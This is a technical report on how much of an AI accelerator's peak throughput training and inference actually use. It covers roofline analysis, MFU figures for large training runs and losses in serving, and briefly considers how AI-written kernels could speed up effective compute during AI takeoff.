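# Unused accelerator capacity and AI-written kernels: how much more computing existing chips could deliver, and what that means for AI takeoff

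## What is the gap between what a chip can do and what it does?

AI accelerators are chips built for the parallel arithmetic that AI requires. The main kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs), most of which come from NVIDIA, and tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs. Companies train large language models on clusters of thousands of these chips, then run the models for customers on similar clusters. Software nearly always falls short of an accelerator's advertised top speed, often by half and sometimes by four fifths. Engineers recover part of the shortfall by rewriting low-level code, and AI systems now do much of that rewriting. The size of the shortfall therefore affects how fast AI could improve using existing chips.

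### Inside an accelerator

A laptop processor has a handful of cores that each work through long, varied sequences of instructions. An accelerator has many simpler units that perform the same arithmetic on different numbers at once. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) examines the NVIDIA B200, a widely used accelerator. The B200 joins two pieces of silicon into a single device with 148 processor blocks, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. Each block contains Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small matrices (grids of numbers) in a single instruction.

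Language models consist largely of matrix multiplications, so the Tensor Cores do nearly all the useful arithmetic. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that each block of the H100, the generation before the B200, can perform 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle in its Tensor Cores, compared with 256 32-bit operations in its general-purpose units. A program that doesn't use the Tensor Cores therefore leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

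A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator, such as a matrix multiplication. Running a language model means launching many kernels one after another. *FlashAttention-2* (2023), a paper about a faster kernel for one step of such models, describes how a kernel loads its inputs from the chip's large memory into small memories beside the arithmetic circuits, computes, and writes the results back to the large memory.

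The two kinds of memory differ greatly in size and speed. On the A100, an older NVIDIA chip, the large memory (high-bandwidth memory, or HBM) holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. The small memory holds 192 kilobytes in each of 108 blocks, about 21 megabytes in all, and delivers an estimated 19 terabytes per second. It is roughly ten times as fast as HBM but has about a four-thousandth of the capacity of the 80-gigabyte version. A large model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, take up many gigabytes, so they have to be stored in HBM and moved to the arithmetic circuits piece by piece. Much of a kernel writer's job is to do as much arithmetic as possible with each piece before the next one replaces it.

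### Peak throughput

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of numbers that can have fractional parts. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A teraFLOP (TFLOP) is a trillion operations, and a petaFLOP (PFLOP) is a thousand trillion. Peak throughput is the most FLOP/s a chip could perform by its specification, and it depends on precision, which is how many bits store each number. The usual reference is BF16, a 16-bit (two-byte) format.

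NVIDIA (2025) lists a B200 at 4.5 PFLOP/s in BF16, but according to a footnote, that figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a fixed pattern. Ordinary matrices do not have that pattern, and without it the figure is 2.25 PFLOP/s, which engineers call the dense peak. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*, a specification page from a chip research firm, lists the same number. NVIDIA's own figures for memory bandwidth differ slightly. The datasheet gives a preliminary figure of 7.7 terabytes per second for this version of the chip, while NVIDIA's page for a server with eight B200s gives 64 terabytes per second in total, or 8 for each.

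In practice, chips fall somewhat short of even the dense peak. Pedersen and colleagues explain that this peak assumes the chip runs at its maximum clock frequency, but under load its power and heat controls keep changing the clock, sometimes by hundreds of megahertz several times a second. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, puts the usual practical limit at 80–85% of the claimed peak for the H100 and B200, and closer to 95% for TPUs.

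### The roofline model

Most of the gap has another cause. Arithmetic needs data, and the chip can often compute faster than its memory can supply numbers. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, gave engineers a simple way to see which limit applies. It rests on a quantity now usually known as arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a kernel performs for each byte it moves to or from the large memory. The attainable speed is then the lesser of two limits:

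attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

A graph of the formula, with speed plotted against intensity, slopes upward and then turns flat, like the edge of a roof. A kernel on the slope is memory-bound, meaning that data movement limits its speed, while one on the flat part is compute-bound, or limited by the arithmetic circuits. The two limits meet at an intensity equal to peak throughput divided by memory bandwidth. For a B200, that is 2,250 trillion FLOP/s divided by 8 trillion bytes per second, or about 281 FLOP per byte. A kernel that does less arithmetic per byte than that cannot reach the peak, however well it is written.

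Matrix multiplication shows how much the corner matters. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they multiply the same parameters by the numbers for every token in a batch. A BF16 parameter costs two bytes to fetch. Each token then uses it for one multiplication and one addition, which is two FLOP. So with one token the intensity is about 1 FLOP per byte, with 100 tokens it is about 100, and in general it roughly equals the number of tokens in the batch, provided the batch is small next to the dimensions of the parameter matrix. On a B200 the formula gives these limits:

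| Tokens in the batch | FLOP per byte | Attainable TFLOP/s | Share of dense peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.4% |
| 32 | 32 | 256 | 11% |
| 128 | 128 | 1,024 | 46% |
| 281 or more | 281 or more | 2,250 | 100% |

An 8,192 by 8,192 parameter matrix occupies 134 megabytes, and a B200 needs about 17 microseconds to read it from HBM. The arithmetic for a single token would take 0.06 microseconds. Almost all of the chip's arithmetic capacity therefore goes unused during the read, and faster arithmetic would not help.

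Some operations stay memory-bound at any size. A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the results. It performs about half a FLOP per byte no matter how long the lists are, because it uses each number only once.

The formula assumes that the chip moves data and computes at the same time. A kernel that does one and then the other can take up to twice as long, and many kernels do worse than that. Williams and colleagues drew lower "ceilings" under the roof, one for each optimization that a program might lack. Their example was a 2008-era AMD processor with a peak of 17.6 billion FLOP/s. Code with an uneven mix of additions and multiplications could reach at most 8.8 billion, and code that also failed to run instructions in parallel could reach only 2.2 billion, an eighth of the peak. Memory bandwidth also had ceilings, ranging from 15 gigabytes per second down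 to 2.7 depending on how the program fetched its data.

A programmer can therefore speed up a kernel by removing waste, which brings it closer to the roof, or by raising its intensity, so that a higher part of the roof applies. Programmers raise intensity by keeping data in the small memory for longer or by handling more tokens at once. This can help even a kernel that already uses all the available memory bandwidth.

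Since 2008, the corner of the roof has moved from about 1 FLOP per byte on the AMD processor to something like 150 to 200 on an A100 and about 298 on an H100. The B200's figure is slightly lower, at 281, but part of the problem has moved onto the chip itself. Between the H100 and the B200, the Tensor Cores went from 1 to 2.25 PFLOP/s while the bandwidth of the shared on-chip memory stayed the same. *FlashAttention-4*, a newer version of the kernel mentioned above, had to account for this. The B200 also has a new on-chip memory for the Tensor Cores, with 256 kilobytes per block. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran note that the older instructions for moving data cannot reach this memory. Using it therefore requires new kernels. Each new generation of chips thus tends to reopen a gap that engineers had partly closed on the last one.

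The same reasoning applies to data moving between chips. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so the chips in a cluster have to exchange intermediate results. SemiAnalysis lists the link between neighboring B200s at 900 gigabytes per second, about a ninth of the memory bandwidth. That puts the corner at 2,500 FLOP for each byte a chip sends. Connections across a data center are even slower.

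### Model FLOPs utilization

The roofline describes one kernel at a time. For a whole training run, engineers use model FLOPs utilization (MFU), which *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) credits to the 2022 paper on PaLM, a Google language model. In its simplest form:

MFU = (tokens per second × 6 × parameters) / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

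The 6 comes from counting the operations in matrix multiplications, as How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* explains. Passing a token forward through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how to adjust the model. This takes two more matrix products of the same size, one for the parameters and one for the inputs to each layer, which adds 4 FLOP per parameter. Running a finished model needs only the forward pass, so it takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

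Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 1,000 B200s and processes 1.5 million tokens per second. Training at that speed requires 1.5 million × 6 × 100 billion FLOP/s, or 900 PFLOP/s. The chips have a combined dense peak of 2,250 PFLOP/s, so the MFU is 40%.

This report uses "utilization headroom" to mean the factor by which achieved throughput could still rise on the same chips. At 40% MFU, headroom is at most 2.5, or about 2 if the practical limit is 80–85% of peak. At 20% MFU, it is at most 5, or a little over 4 under the same practical limit. Utilization this low is common. Pedersen and colleagues found an average of about 20% across a set of NVIDIA's own clusters, where 35–50% counts as healthy, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for the main stage of training one recent language model.

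MFU counts only the arithmetic that the model requires. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later. Like most such reports, *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) leaves this repeated work out of MFU. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, the formula counts only the parameters that the token uses. MFU also differs from the "GPU utilization" that monitoring tools display, because a chip can be busy while doing little of the arithmetic it could. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that GPU utilization can stay high while a memory-bound program's MFU drops.

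Both the numerator and the denominator of MFU can mislead. The simple formula for the numerator leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others, and this omission matters more as texts get longer. For models with unusual designs, the count of required operations can also be wrong. One job in NVIDIA's clusters had a reported MFU of 54%, but counters on the chips measured about 26%. The denominator is the chip's peak speed, which depends on numerical precision, so an MFU figure is hard to interpret without knowing which peak it uses. A B200's BF16 peak doubles in 8-bit arithmetic and doubles again in 4-bit, so a program that looks efficient against the BF16 peak may use a modest share of what the chip offers in a smaller format. The Olmo-core engineers used the BF16 peak even for their 8-bit runs and said so.

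### Effective compute and takeoff

Faster code matters because computing power is one of the main inputs to AI progress, and researchers treat better software as a partial substitute for more computing power. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, if a new training method reaches the same capability with a third of the computation, a company with a fixed budget can train as though it had three times as much computing power. Effective compute is the physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Better kernels are a particularly direct way to raise it, since a company that goes from 20% to 40% MFU gets twice as much training per day from the same chips, with no change to the model or its data.

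Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about whether it would last months or decades, and they define its start and end differently. For instance, Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* measures it from when AI could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy to when AI could automate all of them. In models of this kind, takeoff is shorter when effective compute grows faster during it.

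New chip factories and data centers take years to build, but new code can reach every chip in a cluster within days. If AI systems could get several times more useful work out of existing accelerators within a few months, AI progress could jump without new hardware. There are already small-scale examples of fast gains. *InfraRSI* (2026), an automated system for improving training software, raised the average MFU of four training workloads from 17.4% to 30.0% on the same chips.

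Whether such gains would add up to a jump depends first on how much capacity is recoverable, since no kernel can push a chip past its peak. It also depends on speed, because a threefold gain over five years would look like ordinary progress, while the same gain in three months would be a shock. Finally, it depends on how companies use the additional computing power. The effect on AI research may be small if they use it to serve more customers. But if they use it to run AI systems that do research, those systems might find further improvements, including some unrelated to utilization that would still be possible once the chips were fully used.

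## How much of their chips' peak do large training runs use?

Most published figures for large training runs lie between 20% and 55% of peak. Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* gives MFU for several early models, including 21% for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and 46% for PaLM. PaLM computes two parts of each layer in parallel, which improves its efficiency, so Google warns against comparing it directly with the others. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38–43% for Llama 3.

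More recent figures cover NVIDIA's H100 and its newer Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and two versions sold in racks of 72, the GB200 and GB300. For dense models, in which every token uses every parameter, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% of peak on H100s in a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data. *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques to boost your training efficiency* (Lowman, Costello and colleagues, 2025), from the accelerator rental company Lambda, reports 50–55% on Blackwell chips with Llama 3.1 models and texts of 8,192 tokens.

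*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports NVIDIA engineers' measurements of training speed for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with 685 billion parameters. NVIDIA published a faster result in June 2026. Both results are in TFLOP/s, which the table divides by the chips' dense BF16 peaks (989 for the H100 and 2,500 for the GB200 and GB300). Beam, whose 21% figure appeared earlier, is a model from the US company Reflection AI.

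| Year | Model | Chips | Arithmetic | MFU against 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3, dense | V100 | 16-bit | 21% |
| 2022 | PaLM, dense | 6,144 TPU v4 | 16-bit | 46% |
| 2024 | Llama 3 405B, dense | 8,000–16,000 H100 | 16-bit | 38–43% |
| 2025 | *Deep Ignorance* model, dense | 128 H100 | 16-bit | 56% |
| 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B, dense (vendor test) | 128 GB300 | 16-bit | 53% |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3, mixture of experts (vendor test) | 1,024 H100 | 8-bit | 37% |
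| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3, mixture of experts (vendor test) | 256 GB200 | 16-bit | 34% |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3, mixture of experts (vendor test) | GB300 | 8-bit | 66% |
| 2026 | Beam, mixture of experts | 6,144 GB300 | 16-bit | 21% |

The 2025 results for dense models are higher than Llama 3's, but they come from far smaller clusters, where high utilization is easier to reach. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports close to 50% for small Romanian language models on four H100s. Llama 3's MFU fell from 43% to 41% when Meta went from 8,000 chips to 16,000.

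How much of peak a training run uses can depend more on tuning than on the run's size. *Mecellem Models* (2026), a paper about Turkish legal models, reports medians of 19–21% of peak on up to 400 H100s. When Lowman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 16 B200s, an open-source training program reached 24% with its default settings, which suited the older A100, and 50% with new settings that used the B200's larger memory.

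Across the 22 models for which Epoch AI had estimates, utilization rose by a factor of about 1.1 per year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.0 to 1.2. Training compute grew by a factor of about 4.2 per year, so Epoch left utilization out of its breakdown of that growth. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment in a dispute over past system-level gains, attributes the flat trend in utilization to optimization work that mostly offset rising communication overhead as clusters grew.

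### Readings from the chips themselves

All these figures depend on someone counting the model's operations correctly. Pedersen and colleagues wanted a method that didn't, partly because only about a fifth of the workloads in NVIDIA's clusters reported MFU at all. Their metric, Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU), uses two readings that NVIDIA's chips already provide. One is the fraction of clock cycles in which the Tensor Cores are executing instructions, and the other is the clock frequency:

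OFU = share of cycles with Tensor Cores active × (actual clock / maximum clock)

If the Tensor Cores are active in 40% of cycles while the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, OFU is 32%. The formula works at any precision and requires no knowledge of the model. It leaves out arithmetic in the chip's general-purpose units, but matrix multiplications make up about 99.8% of the operations in a typical layer.

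The researchers first tested the metric on 3,500 matrix multiplications of known size. OFU was typically one or two percentage points too high. Kernels cut matrices into fixed-size tiles and fill any incomplete tile with zeros, and the counters count multiplication by those zeros as work. After the researchers corrected for this padding, at least 95% of the estimates for each chip and number format fell within two points of the true value.

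They then compared OFU with the MFU reported by 608 training jobs that 26 users ran on H100s over two weeks in 2025. Each job used between 8 and 5,888 chips. The averages nearly matched, at 25.0% for OFU and 25.1% for MFU, but the two measures often differed on individual jobs, and their correlation was only 0.53. Much of the difference came from 82 jobs whose training software had miscounted the operations. Without those jobs the correlation rose to 0.78, but the measures still differed by more than ten percentage points on about one job in six, so a single reading is only a rough guide.

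The miscounts came from unusual model designs. The job mentioned earlier had a reported MFU of 54%, about twice the counter reading. Its model compressed data to a quarter of the width before passing it to the experts, but the software didn't account for the compression. The correct MFU was 18%. Other models mixed different kinds of layers, but the software counted every layer as the same kind. For one of these jobs, the reported MFU was 25%, while the counter reading was 16%.

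The counters also helped a team find a simple mistake. The team was training a robotics model on 256 H100s, saw lower utilization than it expected, and recorded what the chips were doing. Someone had merged a debugging setting into the main code. The setting made PyTorch, the underlying software library, check every exchange between chips over a slow route through the CPUs while the Tensor Cores sat idle. Removing it raised utilization by a factor of 2.5 without a new kernel. Similar mistakes may account for some of the low average across NVIDIA's clusters. In December 2026, several of the same engineers introduced Tensor Flop Utilization, a metric for use across large clusters, in a post from NVIDIA (2026).

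### Where the rest goes

The sizes below come from different models and clusters, and some of the losses overlap, so they don't add up to a single total.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, estimates that sharing parameters and their updates between chips adds roughly 10–15% overhead on 64 GPUs. The overhead is higher for mixture-of-experts models, because each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that this traffic can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time before optimization. Engineers hide much of this delay by computing on one batch while another is in transit. Improving this overlap contributed 8% to NVIDIA's June 2026 result. Assigning a job to random machines in a 512-GPU cluster can also make it two to three times slower, according to the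 handbook, because the data then crosses congested parts of the network.

Communication also competes with arithmetic for processor blocks. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a kernel for normalization, a step that rescales numbers between layers. The kernel occupied so many blocks that communication stalled. Replacing it with another existing kernel cut the time per training step by 10%.

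Pipeline idle time arises when engineers split a model's layers into stages on different chips. The last stage has nothing to do until the first batch of data reaches it, and the first stage runs out of work before the last one finishes. Engineers call these gaps bubbles. Meta's formula for Llama 3 gives their size relative to working time:

bubble ratio = (P − 1) / (V × M)

P is the number of chips, or groups of chips, in the pipeline. M is the number of small batches in each training step, and V is the number of slices of the model that each group holds. With four groups, 16 small batches and one slice per group, the ratio is 3/16, or 19%. Giving each group two slices halves the ratio but requires more communication. The formula also helps explain why MFU tends to fall in larger clusters. Meta kept the total batch the same when it doubled the number of chips, so each pipeline had fewer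 small batches. Stages that take unequal time also add waiting, and NVIDIA gained 4% by balancing them.

Chips can also sit idle when a model sends many tokens to one expert and few to another, because some chips are overloaded while others wait. NVIDIA's engineers list this imbalance among the main inefficiencies but don't quantify it. Their DeepSeek-V3 benchmarks avoid it by forcing an equal number of tokens to every expert, which a real training run cannot do so strictly. That may be one reason Beam's MFU is so much lower.

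Even within a single chip, much of the time goes to work other than matrix multiplication, such as normalization and other memory-bound steps. Matrix multiplication takes about 70% of execution time in the dense Llama 3 405B but under half in DeepSeek-V3, whose small experts produce many small matrices. Sorting tokens by expert adds about 9% to the time per layer, even after optimization.

Kernels that combine several steps reduce memory traffic. In Lambda's test of an 8-billion-parameter model, they cut element-by-element addition from 15% of step time to 1.5%. The CPU can also be a bottleneck if it cannot launch kernels as fast as the accelerator finishes them. NVIDIA dealt with this by recording the whole sequence of launches in advance. Together with combined kernels, this made DeepSeek-V3 over 8% faster and GPT-OSS 20B, a much smaller model, 93% faster.

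Recomputation keeps the Tensor Cores busy without adding to MFU, but hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) includes the repeated work. A program that discards all its intermediate results must run the forward pass twice, so training takes 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, and MFU is three quarters of HFU. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reported 44–52% of peak with recomputation included. Google's table lists the same runs at 32–39% MFU. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), about DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, describes recomputation as an "immense tax". Chips with more memory can avoid much of the recomputation, and Beam's main training stage needed none.

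MFU usually describes a run while it is working properly, but large clusters often break down. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, or one every 2.8 hours, though it still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. A chip that slows down without failing can also delay thousands of others that need its results. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a finding that network problems and competing background tasks can slow training by about 35% on average.

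Reflection's engineers tracked goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on training steps that the final model kept. It was 77% over Beam's 21.9-day run, although some of the shortfall came from 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for other purposes. After several fixes, goodput reached 92% in the last few days. The run restarted 103 times. Training usually resumed within ten minutes, but MFU typically took 34 minutes to climb back to 90% of normal, and these slow restarts lowered average MFU from 21% to 18%. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives about 14%, roughly the share of the cluster's peak over the whole period that went into training steps the final model kept.

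Power limits keep even a perfect kernel below a chip's rated peak. The H100's peak is based on a Tensor Core clock speed of 1,830 MHz, but Pedersen and colleagues recorded an average of 1,352 MHz during sustained multiplication of large matrices. At that speed, an H100 can do at most about 730 TFLOP/s, or 74% of its rated peak. Heat also affects throughput at scale, which Meta saw vary by 1–2% over the day as temperatures rose around noon.

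The GB200 and GB300 have the same BF16 peak, yet DeepSeek-V3 trained 18% faster on the GB300 in NVIDIA's 8-bit tests. NVIDIA credits the GB300's larger power budget and larger memory.

### Why MFU figures mislead

The choice of peak can change an MFU figure by a factor of two or more. Lambda's paper cites 5,000 TFLOP/s as the GB300's BF16 peak, which is the sparse figure. At 53% MFU, that peak would imply 2,630 TFLOP/s, more than the chip can do with ordinary matrices, so the percentage must be based on the dense peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s. A reader who applied it to the stated peak would overestimate the speed by a factor of two.

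The choice of which precision's peak to compare against causes a similar problem. NVIDIA's June result for DeepSeek-V3, 1,648 TFLOP/s, is 66% of the GB300's BF16 peak but only 33% of its 8-bit peak. Most of the arithmetic ran in 8-bit, so the 33% is a better guide to how much capacity went unused. The 66% is more useful for comparing training speed with a 16-bit run. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) likewise treats MFU against the BF16 peak in 4-bit training as a measure of effective speed, not of how busy the 4-bit circuits are.

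Many runs mix precisions. For these, Pedersen and colleagues calculate a weighted peak by dividing the total operations by the time they would take if each ran at the peak for its own precision. If half the operations run in BF16 at 2,500 TFLOP/s and half in 8-bit at 5,000, the weighted peak is 3,333 TFLOP/s. Engineers temporarily switched one training run on 6,144 GB200s from mixed precision to BF16 alone. The speed stayed about the same, but MFU rose because the peak in the denominator was lower.

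A rated peak can also be wrong for a particular chip. *LLMQ* (2025) tested large matrix multiplications on several smaller NVIDIA GPUs. The L40S reached three quarters of its advertised peak, while the RTX 5060 Ti, a consumer card, reached 108% of its.

A training run with high utilization can still waste arithmetic, because even MFU counts every operation the model's design calls for, including ones a better design would avoid. Mixture-of-experts models tend to have lower MFU than dense ones, yet they can cost as little as a tenth as much to train to the same quality. A company that went back to dense models to raise its MFU would probably get worse models for the same money.

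### The realistic ceiling

No training run can reach 100% of its chips' rated peak. Chips under full load don't hold the clock speed that the rated peak assumes, and every model includes steps that the Tensor Cores cannot perform. Some communication can't start until a computation finishes, and the chips have no other computation to do while it runs. Pipelines also have to fill and drain, which leaves some chips idle.

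Two of these limits imply a rough ceiling. A chip that sustains 80% of peak during matrix multiplication, and spends 80% of each step on it, reaches an MFU of 64%. Sustaining 80% of peak is realistic for an H100. *Deep Ignorance* uses a measured maximum of 794.5 TFLOP/s, 80% of the rated peak, and by that standard its 56% MFU is 70% of what the chip can deliver. Spending 80% of the step on matrix multiplication is plausible for a dense model. In Lambda's optimized test, matrix multiplication took 69% of the step and attention, which also consists largely of matrix products, took another 18%. The same team came close to 60% MFU on longer texts. Pedersen and colleagues measured sustained matrix multiplication at only about 55% of peak in one GB200 test, but this can't be a general limit for Blackwell if whole training runs have exceeded it.

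A ceiling of 60–65% therefore seems reasonable for dense models in 16-bit arithmetic, though it is probably lower for mixture-of-experts models. The best 16-bit result for DeepSeek-V3 in NVIDIA's March 2026 report was 34% MFU. NVIDIA's later software improvements made 8-bit training about 1.3 times as fast in three months. If most of that speedup carried over to 16-bit training, MFU would reach the low 40s.

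A company that trains dense models at 40% MFU could thus train them up to about 1.5 times as fast. One that trains mixture-of-experts models at 20% could roughly double its speed with methods that NVIDIA has already demonstrated, and might triple it if such models could approach the ceiling for dense models. Fewer failures and faster restarts could add about another fifth on a run like Beam's. Developers of the largest closed models may already have captured some of these gains.

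## How much capacity is lost when models are run?

Running a trained model can use far less of a chip's capacity than training it does. A chip generating a reply for one user may reach less than half a percent of its peak computing speed, because the model has to finish each token before it can start the next. In training, the whole text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at once.

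### Prefill and decode

A model produces a reply in two phases. In the first, prefill, it reads all the prompt's tokens in parallel, much as in the forward pass of training. In the second, decode, it writes the reply one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the model. Prefill is usually compute-bound and decode is usually memory-bound. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that decode takes most of the time for short prompts, but prefill takes most of it beyond a certain prompt length.

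A dense model with 70 billion parameters in BF16 takes up 140 gigabytes. To generate one token for one user, a B200 has to read all of it from its large memory. At 8 terabytes per second, this takes 17.5 milliseconds, so the chip can generate at most 57 tokens per second. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, that comes to 8 TFLOP/s, or 0.36% of the B200's dense peak.

Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, compared prefill and decode on an H100 with four open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. During the main matrix multiplications, the chip's compute circuits ran at 92% of peak in prefill but 7.9% in decode, with one to eight users at a time. Even the 7.9% figure overstates the useful work, because the H100's matrix instruction handles 64 rows at once and each user supplies only one in decode, so most of the work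 that the counters record is padding. For one operation with a single user, the counters showed about 7% of peak, but useful arithmetic was about 0.1%.

The memory was running at about 64% of its top speed, so better kernels could make these multiplications at most 1.6 times as fast. Any further speedup has to come from reading less data or getting more tokens out of each read.

### Batching and the KV cache

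The main way to get more tokens out of each read is to write replies for many users at once. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this to filling many orders with one trip to a warehouse. When Siavashi and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, for 32 users instead of one, the average time per token fell from 22.9 to 0.98 milliseconds, though some of that gain came from shorter texts.

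Batching doesn't reduce the cost of reading each user's own context. To avoid reprocessing all the earlier tokens in every attention step, a model stores two lists of numbers for each of them, called keys and values, in every layer. This store is the KV cache, and its size is:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The key-value heads are the separate sets of keys and values in each layer. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 8 heads each, and every key and every value consists of 128 numbers, so each token of context takes up 256 kilobytes in a two-byte format. *PipeMax* (2026) calculates that the keys and values for 512 users with 1,024 tokens each would need about 133 gigabytes, roughly twice the size of the model.

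The caches take up memory that could hold more users, and the chip also has to read every user's cache at every step. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and otherwise the same cache layout as Qwen3-32B. Each user with 8,192 tokens of context then needs 2.7 gigabytes. A GB300 has the same memory bandwidth as a B200 and, according to NVIDIA (2026), 288 gigabytes of memory. Its limits would be:

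| Users | Data read per step | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total | Share of dense 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 143 GB | 56 | 56 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 161 GB | 50 | 400 | 2% |
| 32 | 226 GB | 35 | 1,130 | 6% |
| 50 | 274 GB | 29 | 1,460 | 8% |

At 50 users the memory is almost full. Batching has raised total output by a factor of 26 and halved each user's speed, but more than 90% of the chip's arithmetic capacity is still unused. Extra memory would help, but reading 2.7 gigabytes of cache for every token would still limit the chip to about 3,000 tokens per second in total, or 17% of peak, no matter how many users it served.

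Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches, because each token uses only a few experts. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model built like DeepSeek-V3, sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so each expert receives one token in 32 on average. An expert on a GB200 needs about 300 tokens at a time to become compute-bound, which means a batch of about 10,000 tokens. One chip can't hold that many caches, so engineers spread the experts over many chips and pool users' requests, which requires more communication between chips.

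### The price of quick replies

A company that wants fast replies has to use smaller batches. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* gives measurements from May 2026, with prompts and replies of about 1,000 tokens each. The tokens per chip include prompt tokens. The last column is an estimate of the share of peak arithmetic used, calculated by dividing the arithmetic for R1's 37 billion active parameters by the GB200's dense 4-bit peak of 10,000 TFLOP/s.

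| Users | Chips | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s per chip | Cost per million tokens | Share of 4-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 286 | 61 | $10.12 | 0.05% |
| 180 | 36 | 164 | 1,149 | $0.53 | 0.9% |
| 2,253 | 44 | 91 | 7,698 | $0.08 | 6% |
| 4,301 | 24 | 43 | 12,660 | $0.05 | 9% |
| 16,130 | 32 | 18 | 14,659 | $0.04 | 11% |

The slowest setting produces 240 times as many tokens per chip as the fastest. Most of that gain is available at moderate speeds. Raising the speed from 18 to 91 tokens per second per user only halves the output per chip, but raising it from 91 to 164 cuts output by a factor of almost seven.

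At moderate speeds, the links between chips become the bottleneck. A GB200 rack joins 72 chips with fast links, but a B200 server joins only eight, and traffic between servers has one-eighteenth of the bandwidth. At 125 tokens per second per user, a GB200 produced 4.4 times as many tokens as a B200, but at 25 tokens per second it produced only 15% more.

### Software remedies

Replies vary greatly in length, and a simple program that waits for the longest reply in a batch leaves places empty after the shorter ones end. If one reply has 1,000 tokens and seven have 100, the batch has eight places for each of 1,000 steps but produces only 1,700 tokens, so 79% of the places go unused. Continuous batching fills each place with a new request as soon as a reply ends. Popular serving programs such as vLLM already use continuous batching, which makes gains like the drop from 22.9 milliseconds to 0.98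 possible in a live service.

Engineers can also run prefill and decode on separate chips. When both share a chip, a long new prompt can delay other users' next tokens. The two phases also work best with different settings. Splitting them requires sending each user's KV cache from one group of chips to the other. Salvator reports in *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Sets the Bar in New MLPerf Inference Benchmark* that GB200 racks with split serving had nearly 50% more throughput per chip on Llama 3.1 405B than conventionally run B200 servers in a 2025 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark. The racks' faster links probably account for some of the difference.

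Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic directly. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes about as long as writing a single token because the chip has to read the parameters either way. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that one with its own. If it accepts each token with probability a, and the draft has k tokens, the average number of tokens per pass is:

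(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With an acceptance rate of 80% and four drafted tokens, each pass yields 3.4 tokens instead of one. The gain is smaller in large batches, where less arithmetic capacity is idle and rejected drafts take capacity from other users. Some models, including DeepSeek's, contain extra layers that draft the tokens themselves, a method called multi-token prediction. Multi-token prediction raised R1's throughput on B200 servers for all three combinations of prompt and reply length that NVIDIA tested. For a newer drafting method called DFlash, NVIDIA advertises speedups of up to 15 times. If the baseline is one token per pass, that requires an average of at least 15 tokens per pass, which is more likely for predictable text such as routine code than for open-ended writing.

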